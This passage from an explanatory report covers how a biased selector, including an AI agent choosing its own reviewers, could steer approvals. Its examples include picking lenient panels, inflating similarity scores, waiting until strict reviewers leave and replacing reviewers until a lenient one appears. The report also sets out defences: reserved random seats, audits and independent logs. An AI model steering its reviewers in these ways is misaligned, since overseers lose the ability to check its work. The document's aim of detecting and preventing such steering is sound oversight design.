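Randomness alone did little to reduce either problem. All three randomised methods used a cap of 90% in this test, which would do little to stop a lone reviewer seeking a rival's paper. A conference worried about such reviewers would need a lower cap, which would further reduce the similarity between reviewers and their assigned papers.

### What a cap cannot stop

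Caps are designed for neutral software, where the danger comes from the people whose bids and profiles it reads. Suppose the selector chooses reviewers to get a flawed item approved. The pool has 20 reviewers, six of them lenient, and each panel has three seats. The selector gives each lenient reviewer a 50% chance of serving and everyone else no chance. The chances add up to 6 × 0.5 = 3, the number of seats, so every panel consists of three lenient reviewers. No reviewer exceeds the 50% cap, and the item always passes.

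A tighter cap still leaves the selector able to influence the outcome. With a cap of one-third, it can put two lenient reviewers, a majority, on every panel. The lowest cap that can fill three seats from 20 people is 15%, which forces the selector to give everyone the same chance of serving. But the selector can still choose who serves together. It could use two lenient reviewers and one strict one 45% of the time, and three strict ones the rest of the time. Each person would then serve on 15% of panels, but the flawed item would pass 45% of the time. If the three reviewers were drawn by lot, it would pass about 20% of the time.

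The selector may not even have to depart from the matching program to get lenient reviewers. The program takes similarity scores as given, so a selector that calculates those scores could rate lenient reviewers as the best matches.

### Seats the selector does not fill

Reserved assignments, which a public rule fills without the selector's influence, limit a biased selector by removing some of its choices. In the original flawed-item example, 30% of a large pool would approve the item, and a selector with a weak predictor raises this to 60% among the people it picks. Suppose each seat instead has a 50% chance of being filled at random from the pool. The chance that a given member would approve the item is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. A panel of three approves the item with probability 3 × 0.45² × 0.55 + 0.45³, or 42.5%, down from 64.8%. This removes about half of the gap between steered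 and random panels, compared with about 61% in the road-video simulations.

Reserving seats for a random draw also makes larger panels useful again. A typical member's chance of approving the flawed item is now 45%. Because this is below half, the panel's approval rate falls to 40.7% with five seats and 36.7% with eleven, whereas a fully steered panel's rate rose with size. In this example, enlarging the panel helps once more than a third of the seats are filled at random.

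A conference or company could instead reserve a fixed number of seats. The table shows how often a panel of three would then approve the flawed item, with the weak predictor and with a perfect one.

| Reserved seats | Majority, weak predictor | Majority, perfect predictor | Unanimity, weak predictor | Unanimity, perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.8% | 100% | 21.6% | 100% |
| 1 | 50.4% | 100% | 10.8% | 30% |
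| 2 | 34.2% | 51% | 5.4% | 9% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Under majority rule, reserving one seat for a random reviewer doesn't help against a perfect predictor, because the two steered members can outvote the third. Under unanimity, the same seat limits approval to 30% however well the selector chooses the others, and with the weak predictor it cuts the approval rate from 21.6% to 10.8%. A company that can appoint only one random reviewer should therefore give that person a veto, although a veto will also block some sound work.

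The draw offers much less protection if the selector can reject its result. A selector that recognizes lenient reviewers and is allowed two replacements could get one 66% of the time. A random draw also preserves any bias already in the pool. If earlier screening had left a pool that was 60% lenient, a fully random panel would approve the flawed item 64.8% of the time, the same rate as the steered panel. Whoever runs the draw therefore needs some control over who gets into the pool.

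### Auditors who do not depend on the audited

The calculations so far assume that each evaluator would give the same verdict no matter who appointed them. But an evaluator who hopes to be chosen again may become more lenient. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of removing this incentive.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid a certified private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure its air and water pollution. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. These rules had little effect. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors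 evidently did not take all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

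- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

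Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The clearest case was airborne particles, where audits showed 7% of plants over the limit and rechecks showed 59%. Under the new system, false reports of compliance were about 80% less common.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when their readings are capped. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties if an auditor reported them accurately.

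Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that the researchers had assigned to them. Better auditors replacing worse ones cannot explain that difference. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the rechecked reading from each audit, finds a difference in the same direction, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect within firms. The auditors probably lied less because the plant could no longer replace them or withhold their fee.

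If an AI system decided whether a contractor got more work, the contractor would have a reason to please it, even if the system couldn't predict anyone's verdicts. This danger differs from steering, in which the system selects people who are already lenient. Random assignment removes the contractor's reason to please the system only if the system also has no control over the contractor's pay or future work.

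### Which change did the work

The Gujarat experiment cannot show how much random assignment contributed, because every plant under the new system got all of its changes at once. Duflo and colleagues considered the sample too small to test each change separately. They also argue that each change depends on the others. Without random assignment, an auditor who expects rechecks still gains from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment won't produce real measurements if the fee is too low to pay for them, and a plant can still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checks the readings.

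Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.257 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, just as the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus mattered, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. The bonus can't explain the whole effect, because auditors under the new system had already reported more pollution in the first year, before it began. The rechecks may also have improved reporting. Audit firms that had recently had one reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they now expected checks there too.

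More frequent government inspections did not have the same effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a second experiment that doubled inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. The researchers think this was because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

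Evidence from Italy bears more directly on assignment itself. Italian mayors appointed the auditors of their own towns' finances until a 2011 reform began to replace appointment with a random draw. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that switched at different times. After the switch, towns ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mostly because they collected more tax. The improvement was greatest where the risk of capture had been highest. The study was not a randomised experiment, and better public finances are only an indirect sign of better auditing. But the reform mainly changed who chose the auditor, so the results support the view that the method of appointment matters.

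Gujarat's regulator approved a similar reform in 2012. According to 3ie (2019), which funded the experiment, the regulator put it into force in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines require random assignment of auditors.

### The price of a random draw

The main objection to random assignment is that it may send work to someone less able to judge it. In Italy, the reform helped more where the auditors were more expert, which Vannutelli interprets as a possible trade-off between independence and knowledge. For conferences, Xing and Brian estimate that capped assignment reduces assignment quality by 5–15%. But such figures measure lost similarity, which is only a prediction of how well someone will review.

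In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) studied reviews from two venues that had used capped random assignment, a workshop with 95 papers and AAAI 2022 with 8,450. The researchers knew each reviewer's chance of being matched to each paper, so they could estimate what standard matching would have produced by giving more weight to reviews that would have been more likely without the cap. Randomizing had lowered reviewers' ratings of their own expertise and confidence only slightly. However, reviewers may misjudge their expertise. Capped random assignment also still strongly favors good matches, so drawing a name from the entire pool would probably lower expertise much more. A reserved seat should therefore go to someone drawn from a list of qualified people, and the selector should not write that list.

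Random draws can also cause delay, because the person drawn may be asleep or on leave. Drawing only from people who are available would be faster, but a coding agent could then wait to submit its patch until the strict reviewers had gone home. It is safer to draw a name first and, if that person can't review in time, draw a replacement by the same rule. Independence can also cost money. The flat fee in Gujarat was almost twice what plants had been paying, though auditors had often taken no real measurements at the old price.

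Random assignment helps less when the pool of reviewers is small. A cap on each reviewer's chance of being assigned to a given paper can't be lower than the number of seats divided by the number of reviewers. One of the conferences that Jecmen and colleagues tested in 2020 had 24 reviewers and needed three per paper, so a 10% cap was impossible because it would have filled only 2.4 seats. If a company requires three approvals for a change to its payment system and only three people understand that system, a random draw changes nothing. If two people understand it, one of them is lenient, and only one approval is required, a fair draw picks the lenient reviewer half the time.

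Such a company could bring in a qualified reviewer from another team or from outside. Gujarat's experiment similarly used engineering colleges for its rechecks. The colleges were certified to audit only a more polluting class of plant, so none of the plants they rechecked could hire them.

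## Detecting a biased choice of evaluators

An outsider usually can't see why a selector chose someone, but may be able to see whom it chose and what those people decided. If the selector favored approval, its panels would approve more often than panels drawn at random from the same pool, and weak items would tend to go to lenient evaluators. Counting how many items each person judges would reveal little, because a selector can swap items between two people without changing those counts, as in the example of Alice and Bob.

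### Comparing chosen panels with random ones

The most direct test is to have two panels judge the same items, one chosen by the selector and one drawn at random, and compare their verdicts. An auditor picks a random sample of items for the test, and neither panel should see the other's verdict. The selector has to commit to its panels before it learns which items the auditor picked, or it could choose fairly for those items alone.

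The number of items depends on how large a gap the auditor wants to find. A common standard accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and asks for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. If the two kinds of panel approve with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and all verdicts are independent, each kind has to judge about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

items, where 7.85 follows from the 5% and the 80%. In the flawed-item example, a steered panel of three approves about 65% of the time and a random one about 22%, so 17 items per arm are enough (an exact calculation for such a small sample would ask for a few more). To tell 30% from 25%, the auditor needs about 1,250 per arm.

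The figure of 17 is optimistic because it assumes that every item is flawed. If only one item in five is flawed, and both kinds of panel approve 90% of the sound ones, overall approval is 76% with random panels and 85% with steered ones. The auditor then needs about 325 items per arm. If both panels judge the same items, about 267 are enough, because differences between items no longer add noise to the comparison. If the same few people serve repeatedly, their verdicts are not independent, and the auditor needs more items.

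A company that can't afford two panels per item could send 10% of its items to random panels only. Distinguishing a rate of 30% from one of 25% would then take about 660 random panels instead of 1,250, but it would also take about 6,000 chosen panels, so the company would wait longer for the result.

### When a gap reflects expertise

A gap between the selected evaluators' judgments and other people's doesn't prove bias, because the selector may have picked people who judge better. Security engineers may reject a patch that looks fine to their colleagues, or approve an unusual fix that their colleagues would reject. To separate expertise from leniency, the auditor needs an outcome that neither the selector nor the evaluators control, such as whether an approved patch later fails.

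In the earlier example of two patch reviewers, the lenient one approved 92% of patches and the strict one 76%. An auditor could detect that gap with about 79 patches per reviewer, but could not tell from it which reviewer was right. Failures among the approved patches would show this, since 16% of the patches sent to the lenient reviewer were flawed and approved, compared with 4% for the strict one. The auditor could detect this difference with about 95 patches per reviewer if every approved flaw were discovered, or about 420 if only a quarter were.

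The auditor should measure failures as a share of all the patches sent to each reviewer, not just the approved ones. Random assignment makes the two sets of patches comparable, but each reviewer then approves a different selection from them. Failures don't reveal good patches that a reviewer wrongly rejected, because nobody runs a rejected patch. To find those, the auditor would have to test some rejected patches in a safe setting. Some questions have no later outcome to check. If labelers are there to say what a community finds offensive, the auditor can only compare their labels with those of a representative sample of that community.

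Breast-cancer screening is an unusually good test of automated routing against an independent outcome. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system scored each scan for risk and decided how many radiologists would read it. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to standard screening.

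The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. A missed tumor can cause symptoms whatever score the software gave it, so these cases check both the software and the radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as the trial was designed to do.

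The trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also notes. There were 82 cases with AI and 93 without. With rates this low, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women per group for an 80% chance of confirming a difference of that size. But screening with AI caught a larger share of the cancers (80.5% compared with 73.8%), and both groups had the same specificity, 98.5%, so the gain did not come from calling back more healthy women. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

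*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) explains that the trial's earlier finding of more detected cancers would be reassuring only if the number of cancers surfacing between screenings did not then rise. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't show how much the routing contributed to the result. The software chose how many readers to use, but not which ones, and it gained nothing from a particular verdict. An update could also change the routing. *Performance across different versions* compared two versions of one AI model and found that the newer one gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening and the older one to 87.1%.

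### Learning from past assignments

Outsiders can check whether past assignments look random without running an experiment. One property-tax board claimed to assign panelists to hearings at random. *Gender Bias and Property Taxes* (2024) compared the hearings chaired by women with those chaired by men, and every characteristic it measured differed by well under 0.1 standard deviations. That fits the board's claim, but such a check can miss steering based on a characteristic that isn't in the data.

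Small courts are harder to check for biased assignment of cases. *Judicial Favoritism of Politicians* (2020) studied small-claims courts in São Paulo with an average of 1.74 judges each and about ten cases per judge. The usual statistical test assumes larger numbers and would have raised too many false alarms. The paper instead compared the differences between judges' caseloads with the differences that random assignment would produce, and found no sign that cases were being steered to particular judges.

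Steering is easier to spot when outsiders know which way each evaluator leans. Wiggin and Dana's *How fair are appellate panel selections* describes how Elbert Tuttle, chief judge of a US appeals court in the 1960s, put at least two liberal judges on each panel to enforce desegregation rulings. If half the available judges are liberal, a random panel of three has a liberal majority half the time. Ten liberal majorities in a row would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 tries, so outsiders could become suspicious after ten assignments without looking at any verdicts.

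Courts may also have good reasons not to assign judges randomly. Levy and Chilton (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, used five years of data from all twelve regional circuits to examine whether American appeals panels are random. Mondaq's *How are appellate panels selected*, which describes their data, lists ordinary reasons why panels might not be. A court may send a returning case to the judges who heard it before, or make sure judges sit with a variety of colleagues. Levy, in *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, argues that some departures from randomness are justified.

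If a selector already uses some randomness, an auditor can estimate what a different selector would have done. Saveski and colleagues did this for the workshop and the AAAI conference that had used capped random assignment, weighting each completed review by

w = (chance of this match under the alternative rule) / (chance under the rule actually used)

For example, suppose a router sends each patch to a lenient reviewer with 80% probability and to a strict one with 20% probability. Of 1,000 patches, the lenient reviewer gets 800 and approves 736, while the strict one gets 200 and approves 152, for 888 approvals in total. The total under an even split can be estimated without repeating any reviews, by multiplying the lenient reviewer's approvals by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the strict reviewer's by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimate is 736 × 0.625 + 152 × 2.5 = 840 approvals, so the router's preference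 added about 48.

The method fails for matches that could never have happened. If the router had never used the strict reviewer, the records would contain none of that reviewer's reviews to reweight. Saveski and colleagues first filled in the worst and best possible values for such matches, but at AAAI 2022 this left a range too wide to be useful. They narrowed it with further assumptions, for example that if one reviewer matches a paper at least as well as another on every measure, and better on one, the first reviews it at least as well. About 20% of comparable pairs of completed reviews at the workshop, and 24% at AAAI, violated this assumption.

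The study measured quality by reviewers' ratings of their own expertise, so its results concern how well reviewers were matched to papers, not how lenient they were. At the workshop, giving text similarity between 75% and 90% of the weight, instead of the organisers' 50%, would have raised expertise. At AAAI, relying mostly on the subject areas that authors and reviewers selected, instead of on text, would have lowered it. Giving positive bids more weight at AAAI might have raised it slightly.

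### Searching for collusion

Members of a collusion ring have to bid on each other's papers, so bids seem a natural place to look for collusion. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* by adding artificial rings to two sets of bids, one mostly real and one synthetic. They then ran several algorithms that look for groups with unusually many bids on each other's papers, including one designed to catch fake product reviews.

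The algorithms could find some large rings but did poorly on smaller ones. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, no algorithm's output overlapped with the true ring by more than 31% on average. This measure divides the number of people who are in both groups by the number who are in at least one, so a flagged group of ten with five real colluders would score 33%. Rings that escaped detection got a member assigned to up to 30% of their papers in one dataset and 24% in the other.

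Honest specialists also bid on each other's work. In the real bids, some presumably honest groups of five had made 80% of the possible bids on each other's papers. Jecmen and colleagues warn that a false accusation could ruin a career, and say organisers should investigate by hand before acting against anyone.

Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in their simulated conference, where colluders targeted papers in their own fields. With 18 colluders among 140 reviewers, one algorithm flagged 89 reviewers, 16 of them colluders. Another, which used only the strongest bids, flagged about four reviewers, three of them colluders, and missed the other colluders.

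A newer method measures how a suspected group's reviews affected the results. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues, 2026) borrows an idea from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which measures each bidder's influence by working out the result without that bidder. The method removes the group's reviews, recalculates which papers the conference would accept, and counts how many of the group's own papers drop out. It also checks whether competing papers' scores rise and whether reviewers disagreed unusually strongly about the group's papers.

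The method repeats each calculation for 200 random groups of the same size and flags the suspected group only if at most one of them has as large an effect. In simulations based on ICLR 2021, the combined checks almost always detected most kinds of ring with about 20 or more members.

Organisers rarely have a suspected group to test, so the researchers also built a search. It sorts reviewers by research interests and institution, then adds and removes people to find the most suspicious groups. Its broad list contained about 80% of an artificial ring's members, but only about 55% of the people on the list were colluders, even for larger rings. For those larger rings, over 90% of the people on a narrower list were colluders, but it contained only about a fifth of the ring's members. For small rings, the broad list had around 150 names, so even if it included all of a ten-person ring, more than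 nine in ten people on it would be innocent.

These results depend on collusion that the researchers added. They also had to invent the reviewer assignments, because only the conference's chairs know who reviewed what. The method could be adapted to an AI agent by removing the reviewers it requests most often and checking whether its approvals fall more than when random reviewers are removed. A positive result would be a reason to change how the agent gets its reviewers, but not to punish the flagged reviewers, who might be sincere and simply lenient.

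### Records for an audit

All of these tests need more than a list of final reviewers and verdicts. *How Eviction Court Governs* (2026) tried to compare judges in Philadelphia who could have received the same cases. Limiting the comparison to similar hearing dates made the cases more alike but left only 28.6% of the eligible cases, and the result was still inconclusive. A record of which judges could have heard each case might have made it possible to keep many of the excluded cases.

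| Record | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The pool, with dates when people joined and left | Whether screening had already skewed it |
| The candidates for each item, with their scores and chances of selection | Whether strict people had a real chance of serving |
| The reason for each choice, written before the verdict | Whether the selector followed its stated criteria |
| Refusals and missing reviews | Whether strict people dropped out more often |
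| Replacements, including requests that someone withdrew and sent again | Whether the selector kept trying until it got a lenient person |
| Overrides, and who made them | Whether someone changed the panel or verdict by hand |

Records of replaced reviewers can be especially useful for detecting bias. Suppose 30% of the pool is lenient, and an agent that recognises lenient reviewers perfectly can replace its reviewer up to twice per item. A list of final reviewers would show only an unusually high share of lenient people, which might have an innocent cause. The full record for 100 items would show that the agent kept the first reviewer in the 30 or so cases where that person was lenient and replaced the first reviewer in all the others.

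Refusals and overrides make any estimate less certain. Saveski and colleagues had to deal with reviewers who submitted nothing or skipped some papers, and with organisers who changed assignments by hand. They assumed that people who submitted nothing were absent for unrelated reasons. That is plausible at a conference, but an auditor could not assume it if the selector could discourage strict reviewers, for example by overloading them.

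The selector shouldn't write these records itself, because it could leave out a withdrawn request or invent a reason for a choice afterwards. The software that sends the requests can log them instead. That software should also record the selector's version and any predictions the selector made about evaluators' verdicts, since an accurate prediction of leniency just before each choice would be strong evidence of how the selector chose.

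### Who chooses the auditors

Someone also has to choose the auditors, and could choose lenient ones. Adding auditors to check the first doesn't help if the same party picks them too. This problem matters most when whoever appoints the auditors gains from a clean report and nobody else can check the auditors' judgment. Gujarat's polluting plants were in that position when they hired their own auditors. The problem matters much less when the audit is a calculation that a critic can repeat.

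A random draw is one way to stop the regress, because it replaces someone's discretion with a rule. *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science* (2020) points out that many democracies draw a judge at random from those qualified to hear the case, because if litigants could influence the choice, the richer and better connected would have an advantage in finding a sympathetic judge. To make a draw of auditors easy to verify, a company could publish a numbered list of candidates and announce that a future public lottery result will decide among them.

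Whoever writes the list can still bias it. The random-panel test has the same weakness, because a selector that has filled the pool with lenient people can choose fairly among them and pass. Rabinovitz and colleagues' method also stops working once colluders make up more than half of the reviewers. In either case, the auditor has to bring in people from outside the pool.

People with opposing interests can write the list of evaluators together. For a coding agent, the team that wants the change and the team that would have to repair a failure could each propose qualified auditors and object to the other's choices, giving reasons. The choice of auditor also matters less when there are outcomes that don't depend on the auditor's judgment, such as a software crash or a cancer found between screenings, though someone still has to record them honestly.

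If the records are public, any critic can audit them, so nobody has to choose an auditor. *Assessing randomness in case assignment* (Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern, 2018) studied Brazil's Supreme Court using data the court had supplied. Conferences can't simply publish reviewers' names, as the threats and bribes after the ICLR leak showed. They could release records under pseudonyms after decisions are final, but in a small field readers might still guess who the reviewers were. A conference in such a field could let an outside body that its organisers do not appoint inspect the records in private.
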